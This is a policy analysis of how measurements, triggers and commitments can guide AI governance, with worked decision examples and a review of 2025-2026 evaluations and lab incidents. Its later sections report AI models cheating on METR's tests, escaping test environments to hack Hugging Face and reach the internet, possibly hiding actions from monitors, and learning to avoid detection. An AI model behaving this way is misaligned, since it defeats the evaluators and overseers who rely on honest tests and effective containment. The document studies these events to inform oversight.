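1. The decision, stated as something a particular body could do or not do.
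2. Its last useful start date.
3. The pivotal question behind it.
4. An *indicator*, meaning something measurable that bears on that question.
5. The result that would change the choice.
6. The new choice.
7. Who must act, and with what money and legal powers.

Each entry limits what can go in the next. The start date rules out indicators whose results would arrive too late, and the pivotal question rules out figures that don't help answer it. If nobody can fill in the fifth entry, the indicator fails the value-of-information test, because no result would change what anyone does.

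Many monitoring projects begin at the fourth entry instead, with data that someone already collects. For AI, that usually means scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Officials follow mathematics scores because they are easy to get, although few decisions depend on whether a model solves 60 or 80 per cent of the problems. Nobody has worked out when the scores would be needed, so they may come a year too late. And if a result isn't tied to a decision, officials can interpret it to suit the policy they already prefer.

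Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because an official cannot tell from a 20 per cent chance of some event whether a particular action would change that chance.

### RAND's indicators

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues start from the questions that divide forecasters: whether larger versions of today's systems would be enough for AGI, how quickly very capable AI would change the economy, and how fast AI would keep improving once it matched people at important cognitive tasks. Their table links five kinds of indicator to these questions and to national security.

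| Area | What to monitor | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Scores on tests designed so that memorised answers do not help | Whether current methods can produce general reasoning |
| Automation of AI research | The share of research and engineering tasks that AI does, and its part in new research directions | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity of workers at different skill levels, use beyond pilot projects, national productivity figures | How far economic change lags behind capability |
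| Spending on computing power | The cost of training runs, and whether larger runs still bring better models | Whether current methods are reaching diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Security agencies' assessments of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations or only describe them |

To settle the first question, they would check whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle new kinds of problem as well as familiar ones. They are less hopeful about settling the economic question. People have taken up AI very quickly, with little visible effect on national productivity. One would expect this if AI were spreading slowly, but also if a boom were coming and firms were still reorganising to use AI. A government whose decision depends on this question should not count on having an answer in time.

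The table ends with the pivotal question and has no column for decisions, dates or thresholds. An official who saw an indicator change would learn which camp of forecasters the change supported, but not what to do in response.

Elsewhere in their report, Sarma and colleagues do give two examples of a *trigger*, a stated observation meant to prompt a response or review. They say governments should revise plans that assume a long timeline if AI systems show that they can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Their advice to base security policy on capabilities and labour policy on economic effects also applies to choosing triggers. But they warn that observing and then updating may be unrealistic if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, because the most important decisions could have to be made before any of these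 questions is settled.

### Three decisions in full

The next table fills in the seven entries for a security measure, a labour-market measure and a review of AI policy. The dates and thresholds are invented.

| Entry | Vaccine plant | Unemployment benefits | AI policy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Start construction | Extend payments beyond six months | Reopen plans that assume slow AI progress |
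| Last useful start date | Month 21 | Four months after layoffs begin to rise | 15 months before AI progress outruns existing oversight |
| Pivotal question | Will AI enable amateurs to make a dangerous pathogen by month 36? | Will workers who lose their jobs find others before their benefits end? | Is AI greatly speeding up AI research? |
| Indicator | A trial of novices with and without AI, due in month 18 | The number of people from exposed occupations who are claiming benefits | The share of research tasks that AI does at leading companies |
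| Result that would change the choice | Novices with AI succeed at a rate fixed beforehand | Three monthly figures in a row at least 50 per cent above the year before | The share passes 25 per cent at any company |
| New choice | Sign the construction contract | Pay for six more months | Begin a three-month review and monthly monitoring |
| Who must act | The health minister, from a reserved budget | The labour ministry, under a law already in force | The AI regulator, using reports that companies must file |

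### A demonstrated capability

The health ministry has already designed its vaccine plant and bought the site. Construction takes 15 months, and the plant has to be ready by month 36. Suppose construction costs 20 and the plant would prevent 80 of damage if amateurs gain the ability. The action threshold is then a 20/80, or 25 per cent, probability that they gain it. The ministry puts that probability at 10 per cent, so without new evidence it should not build.

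The trial matters if it can lift that estimate above 25 per cent. A result's *likelihood ratio* determines how far it should move an estimate. This ratio is the probability of the result if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no. Suppose the novices using AI have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding if amateurs will gain the ability by month 36, and a 7 per cent chance if they won't. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 10.

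The calculation is easiest in odds, where a probability of 10 per cent is 1 to 9. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 9, which is a probability of 10/19, or about 53 per cent. That is well above the threshold, so the ministry should build. If the novices fail, the odds are multiplied by 30/93 instead, the probability drops to about 3.5 per cent, and the ministry should hold off.

The same reasoning shows how strong a result has to be before anyone runs the trial. With *p* for the current probability and *t* for the action threshold, a result justifies action only if

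likelihood ratio ≥ [t/(1 − t)] / [p/(1 − p)]

| Probability before the trial | Ratio needed to reach 25% | Probability if the novices succeed | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.3 | 17% | No |
| 5% | 6.3 | 34% | Yes |
| 10% | 3 | 53% | Yes |
| 20% | 1.3 | 71% | Yes |

An official who starts at 2 per cent can fully accept the trial's result and still vote against building. The ministry should find out whether such an official has a veto before it pays for the trial.

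A written virology test would be cheaper than a laboratory trial but much less useful. Book knowledge may not help someone who cannot handle the materials, so a model might pass in 95 per cent of the futures in which amateurs gain the ability and in 80 per cent of those in which they don't. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, and a pass would raise the probability that amateurs gain the ability from 10 per cent to about 12.

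*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to single probabilities of this kind because ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. If one side of a die has a star and three others might have one, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. CSET therefore recommends methods that report both what the evidence supports and what it leaves possible.

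The ministry can allow for some of this by running the calculation across a range. If it can say only that the probability is between 5 and 20 per cent, success in the trial raises the range to between 34 and 71 per cent. That whole range is above the threshold, so the ministry can decide without a more precise estimate. With a ratio of 3, the range would be 14 to 43 per cent and the result would not settle the decision.

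### Displaced workers

The labour ministry has to decide within four months of the first layoffs, because ordinary benefits last six months in this example and switching on the extension takes two. Each monthly figure appears a month late, so three months of figures are complete at the end of month four, just in time for the decision. If the ministry waited for six months of figures, it would decide in month seven and start paying in month nine, three months after the first workers' benefits ended.

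This timetable assumes that the law and the payment system already exist. Both take years to create, and no indicator would give that much warning, so creating them should not depend on a trigger.

The pivotal question also leaves out whether AI caused the layoffs. People without work need the money either way, and statisticians might take years to separate AI's effect from a recession's. The cause matters more for a retraining scheme, since it would be a mistake to train people for jobs that AI is about to take over.

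The number of claimants is a better indicator than a survey asking firms how much AI helps them, because people can misjudge how much it helps. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers in the trial took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

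If AI displaced a large share of office workers within a few months, the extension would still reach them, but the payments might end before comparable jobs appeared. The row works for gradual change, so a government that also worries about sudden change needs a separate row with a larger response.

### Automated AI research

The meaning of RAND's 50 per cent trigger depends on what one counts. Suppose programming takes 60 per cent of a research team's hours, and choosing and interpreting experiments takes the rest. If AI does all the programming, it has automated more than half of the work measured in hours, but none of the decisions about what to study.

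Counting hours gives an upper limit on how much faster the research can go. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the team can work at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50 per cent, five times at 80 per cent and 20 times at 95 per cent, so most of the acceleration comes when AI already does most of the work. A shortage of computing power could slow research further. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace as discoveries get harder, so the regulator should track the pace of progress as well as the share of work AI does.

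The other RAND trigger, AI completing software projects that last several weeks, has similar gaps. It doesn't specify how often the AI must succeed, what kind of project counts or who judges the result. The success rate matters because a company could not leave a system to work unchecked if it succeeded only half the time, even if that rate is impressive.

A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose the regulator expects AI progress to outpace existing oversight 12 months after companies have automated half of their research. The review takes three months and any measures it might recommend take another 12, so with a trigger at 50 per cent the measures would be three months late. If companies pass 25 per cent six months before they pass 50, a trigger at 25 per cent leaves three months to spare. The earlier trigger will sometimes lead to an unnecessary review,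 but that is a minor drawback.

Getting the figure at all is the harder problem. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that much of the best information about automating AI research stays inside the companies. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most informative records are internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. Outsiders mostly have to rely on reports from the companies' own researchers, who have reasons to stress how much AI contributes. A company may also hesitate to be the only one to publish, for fear of regulation or bad publicity.

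A reporting duty is therefore the first step in this row, but someone must also be ready to use the reports. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid improvement in AI. If the Center wrote them beforehand, a review could start from an existing plan.

### How much near-term evidence would change minds

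All three rows assume that people can agree on what a result would mean. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested how far this holds for the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed.

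The 11 sceptics were two subject experts and nine superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls.

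The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Even these small changes were partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how politicians and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

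Adversarial collaborations often change beliefs only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that events might answer by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising. For each, participants estimated how likely a yes was and what they would then think of the risk by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues used the answers to calculate how much each question would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. They call this the value of information, but it measures a change in belief rather than an improvement in a decision. With *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for a yes to the nearer question, it amounts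 to

H(P(U)) − [P(C) · H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) · H(P(U | not C))]

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The function *H* is zero when a person is certain and highest at 50 per cent. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20 per cent. She sees a 35 per cent chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. That would raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 15.7. The answer would remove about 2 per cent of her uncertainty, which was typical of the better questions for the concerned group.

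A second measure was how much an answer would narrow or widen the gap between a sceptic's and a concerned participant's estimates of the risk. The question that narrowed it most was whether METR or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair, the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent. Some answers would widen the gap. If prominent safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, concerned participants would feel much safer, while the sceptics would not change their view.

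The table gives median answers for several questions. The starting estimates were 25 per cent for the concerned group and 0.1 per cent for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that models can copy themselves and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
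| AI causes two separate disasters with rising death tolls | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The US requires tests before companies deploy AI | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The last two questions had no value for the median person on either side, although people often discuss them as important signs. The most informative question for each group was whether respected people on its own side would change their minds. With so few participants, many of the rankings could be due to chance.

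The figures for required testing are not a reliable measure of the policy's effect, because participants mostly estimated what the world would be like if an event happened, not what the event would cause. A government might require tests because AI had become more alarming, so the risk could be higher in worlds with the policy even if the policy reduced it. The same problem affects RAND's proposal to make forecasts more useful by asking how they would change under different policies. Forecasters would need to say how much of the change the policy would cause.

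Near-term evidence can be useful for decisions even when it moves estimates this little. Suppose Alice can spend 25 to prevent a loss of 100, so she spends it only if she thinks the loss is more than 25 per cent likely. Her current estimate is 20 per cent, so she does not spend it. A yes to some near-term question would raise her estimate to 28 per cent and change her choice. That makes the question worth about 1.05 to her, or 7 per cent of what a perfect forecast would be worth. Another question might move her estimate anywhere between 10 and 24 per cent and be worth nothing for this decision, because her estimate would stay below 25 per cent.

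The sceptics would also react strongly to some events they consider unlikely. A finding that models can copy themselves and evade shutdown would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Whether that would change the sceptic's policy depends on their threshold for acting. One sceptic thought a 1 per cent chance that most of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. For someone with that view, much of the disagreement about probabilities does not affect the decision.

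AI has since advanced faster than both groups expected. In the 2022 tournament from which the sceptics came, superforecasters thought AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts thought 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. A follow-up that September found that superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

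This is a good reason to distrust their dates for AI capabilities, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of catastrophe. When the 2023 sceptics considered the possibility that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, their median estimate of the risk rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Most of them already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed with the concerned group about what would happen afterwards, and mathematics scores have little bearing on that.

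### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still be able to agree on what to do if it shows a particular ability. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay deployment, or even further development, until they are ready. One of his examples is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

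The promise requires nothing extra if the capability never appears, so people who doubt it will appear can sign too. The median sceptic in the forecasting study gave a 1 per cent chance that evaluators would find models able to copy themselves and evade shutdown. If the agreed response cost 100, that sceptic would expect to pay 1. The median concerned participant would expect to pay 25, but would get the response if the capability they worried about appeared. Developers also gain a reason to work on safeguards early, because they will face a delay if the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready.

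A sceptic may sign because they think they will probably never have to act on the promise. If the finding then appears, they may raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe only to 1 per cent and conclude that the agreed response is excessive. The agreement then depends on someone who no longer wants to keep it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit avoids this problem because it requires only what the regulator will think best at the time, but a commitment between people with different beliefs cannot match what each of them will think best.

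Sarma and colleagues recommend using indicators to organise regular assessment and give people a shared vocabulary, rather than as "trip wires" that automatically set off strategic responses. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their meaning once AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They point out that AI has passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone.

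A large 2023 survey of AI researchers supports the point about specification. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which may sound almost the same. A treaty that used one phrase when its drafters meant the other could set its trigger decades too early or too late.

The history of missed milestones is weaker evidence. In most of those cases, nobody had attached a response to the milestone beforehand, so the lack of action shows what happens when governments keep full discretion. It may also show that passing an examination was a poor sign of danger, which would be a reason to choose better thresholds. (How companies have behaved when their own commitments came due is a matter for the next section.)

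### Triggers, reviews and discretion

A *binding trigger* requires a stated response when a stated result occurs. A *mandatory review* requires someone to reconsider the policy by a set date if the result occurs. *Discretion* lets officials look at the evidence and decide whether to do anything.

The vaccine plant example shows the possible losses from each. If amateurs gain the ability, the damage is 100 without the plant and 20 with it. Amateurs gain the ability in 10 of 100 futures. The trial raises an alarm in 7 of those 10 and a false alarm in 6.3 of the other 90. Suppose a review would reject two thirds of the false alarms and, by mistake, one of the seven true ones.

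| Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never build | 10 |
| Binding trigger: build after every alarm | 7.1 |
| Review that takes three months | 6.8 |
| Review that takes four months | 10 |
| Discretion, if officials act on half of the alarms at random | 8.5 |

The review is slightly better than the binding trigger if it finishes by month 21. If it finishes a month later, it is worthless, because the plant can no longer be ready in time. Letting officials decide could work better than either if they judged well, since they would know things the rule left out. But they would be under pressure from people who did not want to pay.

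A review with a default combines some of the advantages. The ministry could announce that construction will start in month 21 unless the reviewers publish a reason against it before then. If they are late or cannot agree, construction goes ahead. Like a review clause in a law, this suits cases where inaction would do more damage than an unnecessary response.

A binding trigger fits the unemployment benefits best, because the figures come out every month, statisticians have measured them for decades, and the ministry can end the payments if the alarm was false. The Extended Benefits programme in the United States already works similarly, adding weeks of payments in a state when unemployment there passes levels fixed by law. A mandatory review makes more sense for the automation of AI research, because the share of automated work is hard to define, companies control the data, and nobody yet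 knows which response would be right. RAND's own triggers also prompt a reassessment and leave the response open. Its advice is therefore closer to Karnofsky's than the warning about trip wires suggests, although the two still differ on dangerous capabilities, where he wants the response fixed in advance.

### Signposts for failing assumptions

No table of observations will cover every surprise. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), by the RAND researcher James Dewar, addresses this problem with a method for testing existing plans. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both *load-bearing* (the plan would need major changes if they failed) and *vulnerable* (they could fail within the plan's lifetime). For each of these, they look for a *signpost*, an event or threshold that indicates the assumption is weakening or strengthening. They also consider *shaping actions*,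 which help keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

A signpost warns planners that an assumption behind their plan may fail but, unlike a binding trigger, need not prescribe a response. It should appear early enough for planners to choose a new measure and put it into effect before the assumption fails.

A government that relies on AI companies to make their models refuse dangerous requests is assuming that nobody can download an equally capable model and strip out its safeguards. A useful signpost would be how long downloadable models take to match the best restricted ones. If that lag were 12 months and a replacement for the safeguards took nine months to set up, the government could wait until a dangerous restricted model appeared before starting work on the replacement. If the lag fell to six months, it would have to start earlier, even though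 the safeguards would still be working. An agreement that developers will not publish the most dangerous models would be a shaping action. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would be a hedging action, since it would still help after the safeguards had failed.

The unemployment plan also has a load-bearing assumption, which is that most people who lose their jobs will eventually find comparable ones. The monthly count of claimants would not quickly show that this assumption had failed, because the count also rises in an ordinary recession. A better signpost would be the share of people from exposed occupations who find work at similar pay within six months. If that share kept falling while the rest of the economy grew, extending benefits for another six months would be the wrong response, and the ministry would need to reconsider the plan before the payments ended.

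## How AI measurements and trigger commitments have performed

Observe-and-update works only if someone makes the decisive observation in time and the people in charge then do what they said they would. Both happened in some cases in 2025 and 2026, but some of the evidence came late or was hard to interpret, and companies rewrote some commitments that had become hard to keep.

### A trial of laboratory novices

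The decision to build the vaccine plant depended on a trial comparing novices with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a real trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

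Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI may have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. There were signs that AI helped modestly. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent, against 55), and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

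The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The health ministry put the chance that amateurs would gain the ability at 10 per cent, and would build the plant if its estimate rose above 25 per cent. Suppose AI already doubles a novice's odds of finishing the core tasks if amateurs are going to gain the ability. The trial would then miss the effect 64 per cent of the time. If AI makes no difference, the trial would come out negative about 95 per cent of the time. A negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, and lowers the ministry's estimate only from 10 per cent to 7. An official who began at 30 per cent would end at 22 and stop supporting the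 plant. The official would be using the evidence correctly, but a larger trial could easily reverse that decision.

The results also concern models that developers have since replaced. The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra before the end of September. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because models, software tools and users' skills all improve. But the participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

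Some of the delay was justified, because the researchers had to assess samples without knowing who had produced them and a board of security and virology experts had to authorise publication. A health ministry could still save months by arranging to see results before publication and by starting each new trial before researchers have written up the last one.

### When a measure runs out of range

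To measure an AI model's *time horizon*, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. These tests are quicker than laboratory trials, but they reveal little about a model that can complete nearly all the tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

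The following month, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible results, depending on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

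| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating also removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

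A government that had adopted RAND's trigger of AI completing software projects that last several weeks would have struggled to tell whether Sol had met it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol's horizon could be 11.3 hours, about a day and a half of work, or 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, depending on how evaluators count cheating. A trigger based on this measure has to specify the counting rule in advance so that each side can't choose the one that gives the answer it wants.

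METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may well be right, but an evaluator who assumes that the trend has continued cannot detect a break in it. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on such evaluations as formal oversight.

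METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But it said it could worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would then face the same problem as the officials who disagreed about what a failed test meant.

In November, METR published results from a new set of tasks, six months after warning about the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Even if it doubles every four months,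 it nearly triples in the six months between METR's warning and its new results. A decision due in the summer of 2026, during that gap, would have had no reliable measurement to draw on.

The new set also includes tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

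Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that such charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He says that tests a computer can mark favour tidy tasks, whereas real work is messy. His evidence is data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, a trigger tied to the chart will go off too early. That would matter little if the trigger only starts a review, but a great deal if it starts an expensive building programme. His evidence is also limited, because companies choose which internal data to release, and he notes that Anthropic has released less than OpenAI.

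Scores also depend on the software around a model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with supporting software tailored to it and 62.7 per cent with a neutral version. A trigger set at 90 per cent would have gone off only with the tailored software. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so a law that names a particular test may still be in force after the test has stopped being useful.

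### Laws on a slower clock

Legislation takes longer than either kind of measurement. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and even audits that begin on 1 January will come more than 13 months after METR's November results. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, it will by then be 10 to 13 times as long, having gone from a working week to about a quarter of a year. Growth may be slower, as Naam expects, but auditors will probably still face systems quite different from those legislators had in mind.

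That is no reason to postpone the law. Legislators can set the commitment first and leave the choice of tests open to adjustment, as the Montreal Protocol did with its details. Waiting for a better study would add to the delay, since the Boston trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication.

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. At a doubling time of four months, the length of task that AI can complete grows eightfold between annual assessments. They recommend following several imperfect indicators in real time, because no single measure is likely to stay reliable.

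AI companies can respond much faster than legislatures because they control their own systems. Some also promised what they would do if a model became dangerous, and several of those promises were seriously tested for the first time in 2026.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and guides the company's response to each. For cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also at that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

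On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which Astra acted on its own.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on an existing test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and asked experts to assess Astra's attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

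OpenAI thus began to respond 25 days before it was sure. If its commitment had required proof, Astra would have remained under weaker controls for most of August. The company could act on a possibility relatively easily because it could reverse the controls if the alarm proved false.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September but initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It argued that the safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and that defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do. In a test with prompts designed to bypass the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring.

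In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning it more reliably acts as its developers intend. By METR's reasoning in June, a model that had learned to recognise a trap could also produce the same result.

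The commitment's main weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them good enough. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, so outsiders cannot easily tell what result would have kept Astra off the market.

OpenAI had also announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an admission that the rulebook was outdated. OpenAI had good reason to revise it, because the summer had shown how dangerous a model can be before its release. Still, outsiders have less reason to rely on a company's rules if it rewrites them in the month when the highest threshold first matters.

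### Pauses that followed incidents

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, which Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name. Astra, the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, was not involved. The most serious incident so far therefore came from less capable models, and the Critical threshold provided no warning because they were below it.

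OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied all of them to its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on the activities it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller training runs continued. The company said that the new security measures had brought great cost and delay, and that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

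One of the new rules is a trigger with a default. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default if doubt remains is therefore to stop, just as the default in the vaccine plant's review was to build.

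The August measures did not prevent another incident. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training on 1 October.

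The pause therefore produced evidence as well as delay, but OpenAI still decided for itself when to resume. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified this.

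OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company said it had to balance capability against unauthorised behaviour. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so a good result for one model was a poor guide to the next. OpenAI gave up a planned product when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is stronger evidence of restraint than a short pause in research.

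In November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) also describes OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Evaluators can calculate perplexity without first timing people on tasks that take weeks, so using it could avoid one of METR's difficulties. Perplexity does not directly measure whether a model is dangerous, and OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

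### Anthropic's pledge and its replacement

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, Semafor reported, and said it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Whether it pauses now depends partly on what rivals do, as well as on how dangerous its own models are. A company in a close race could therefore continue development even after observing the danger it had once promised to pause for.

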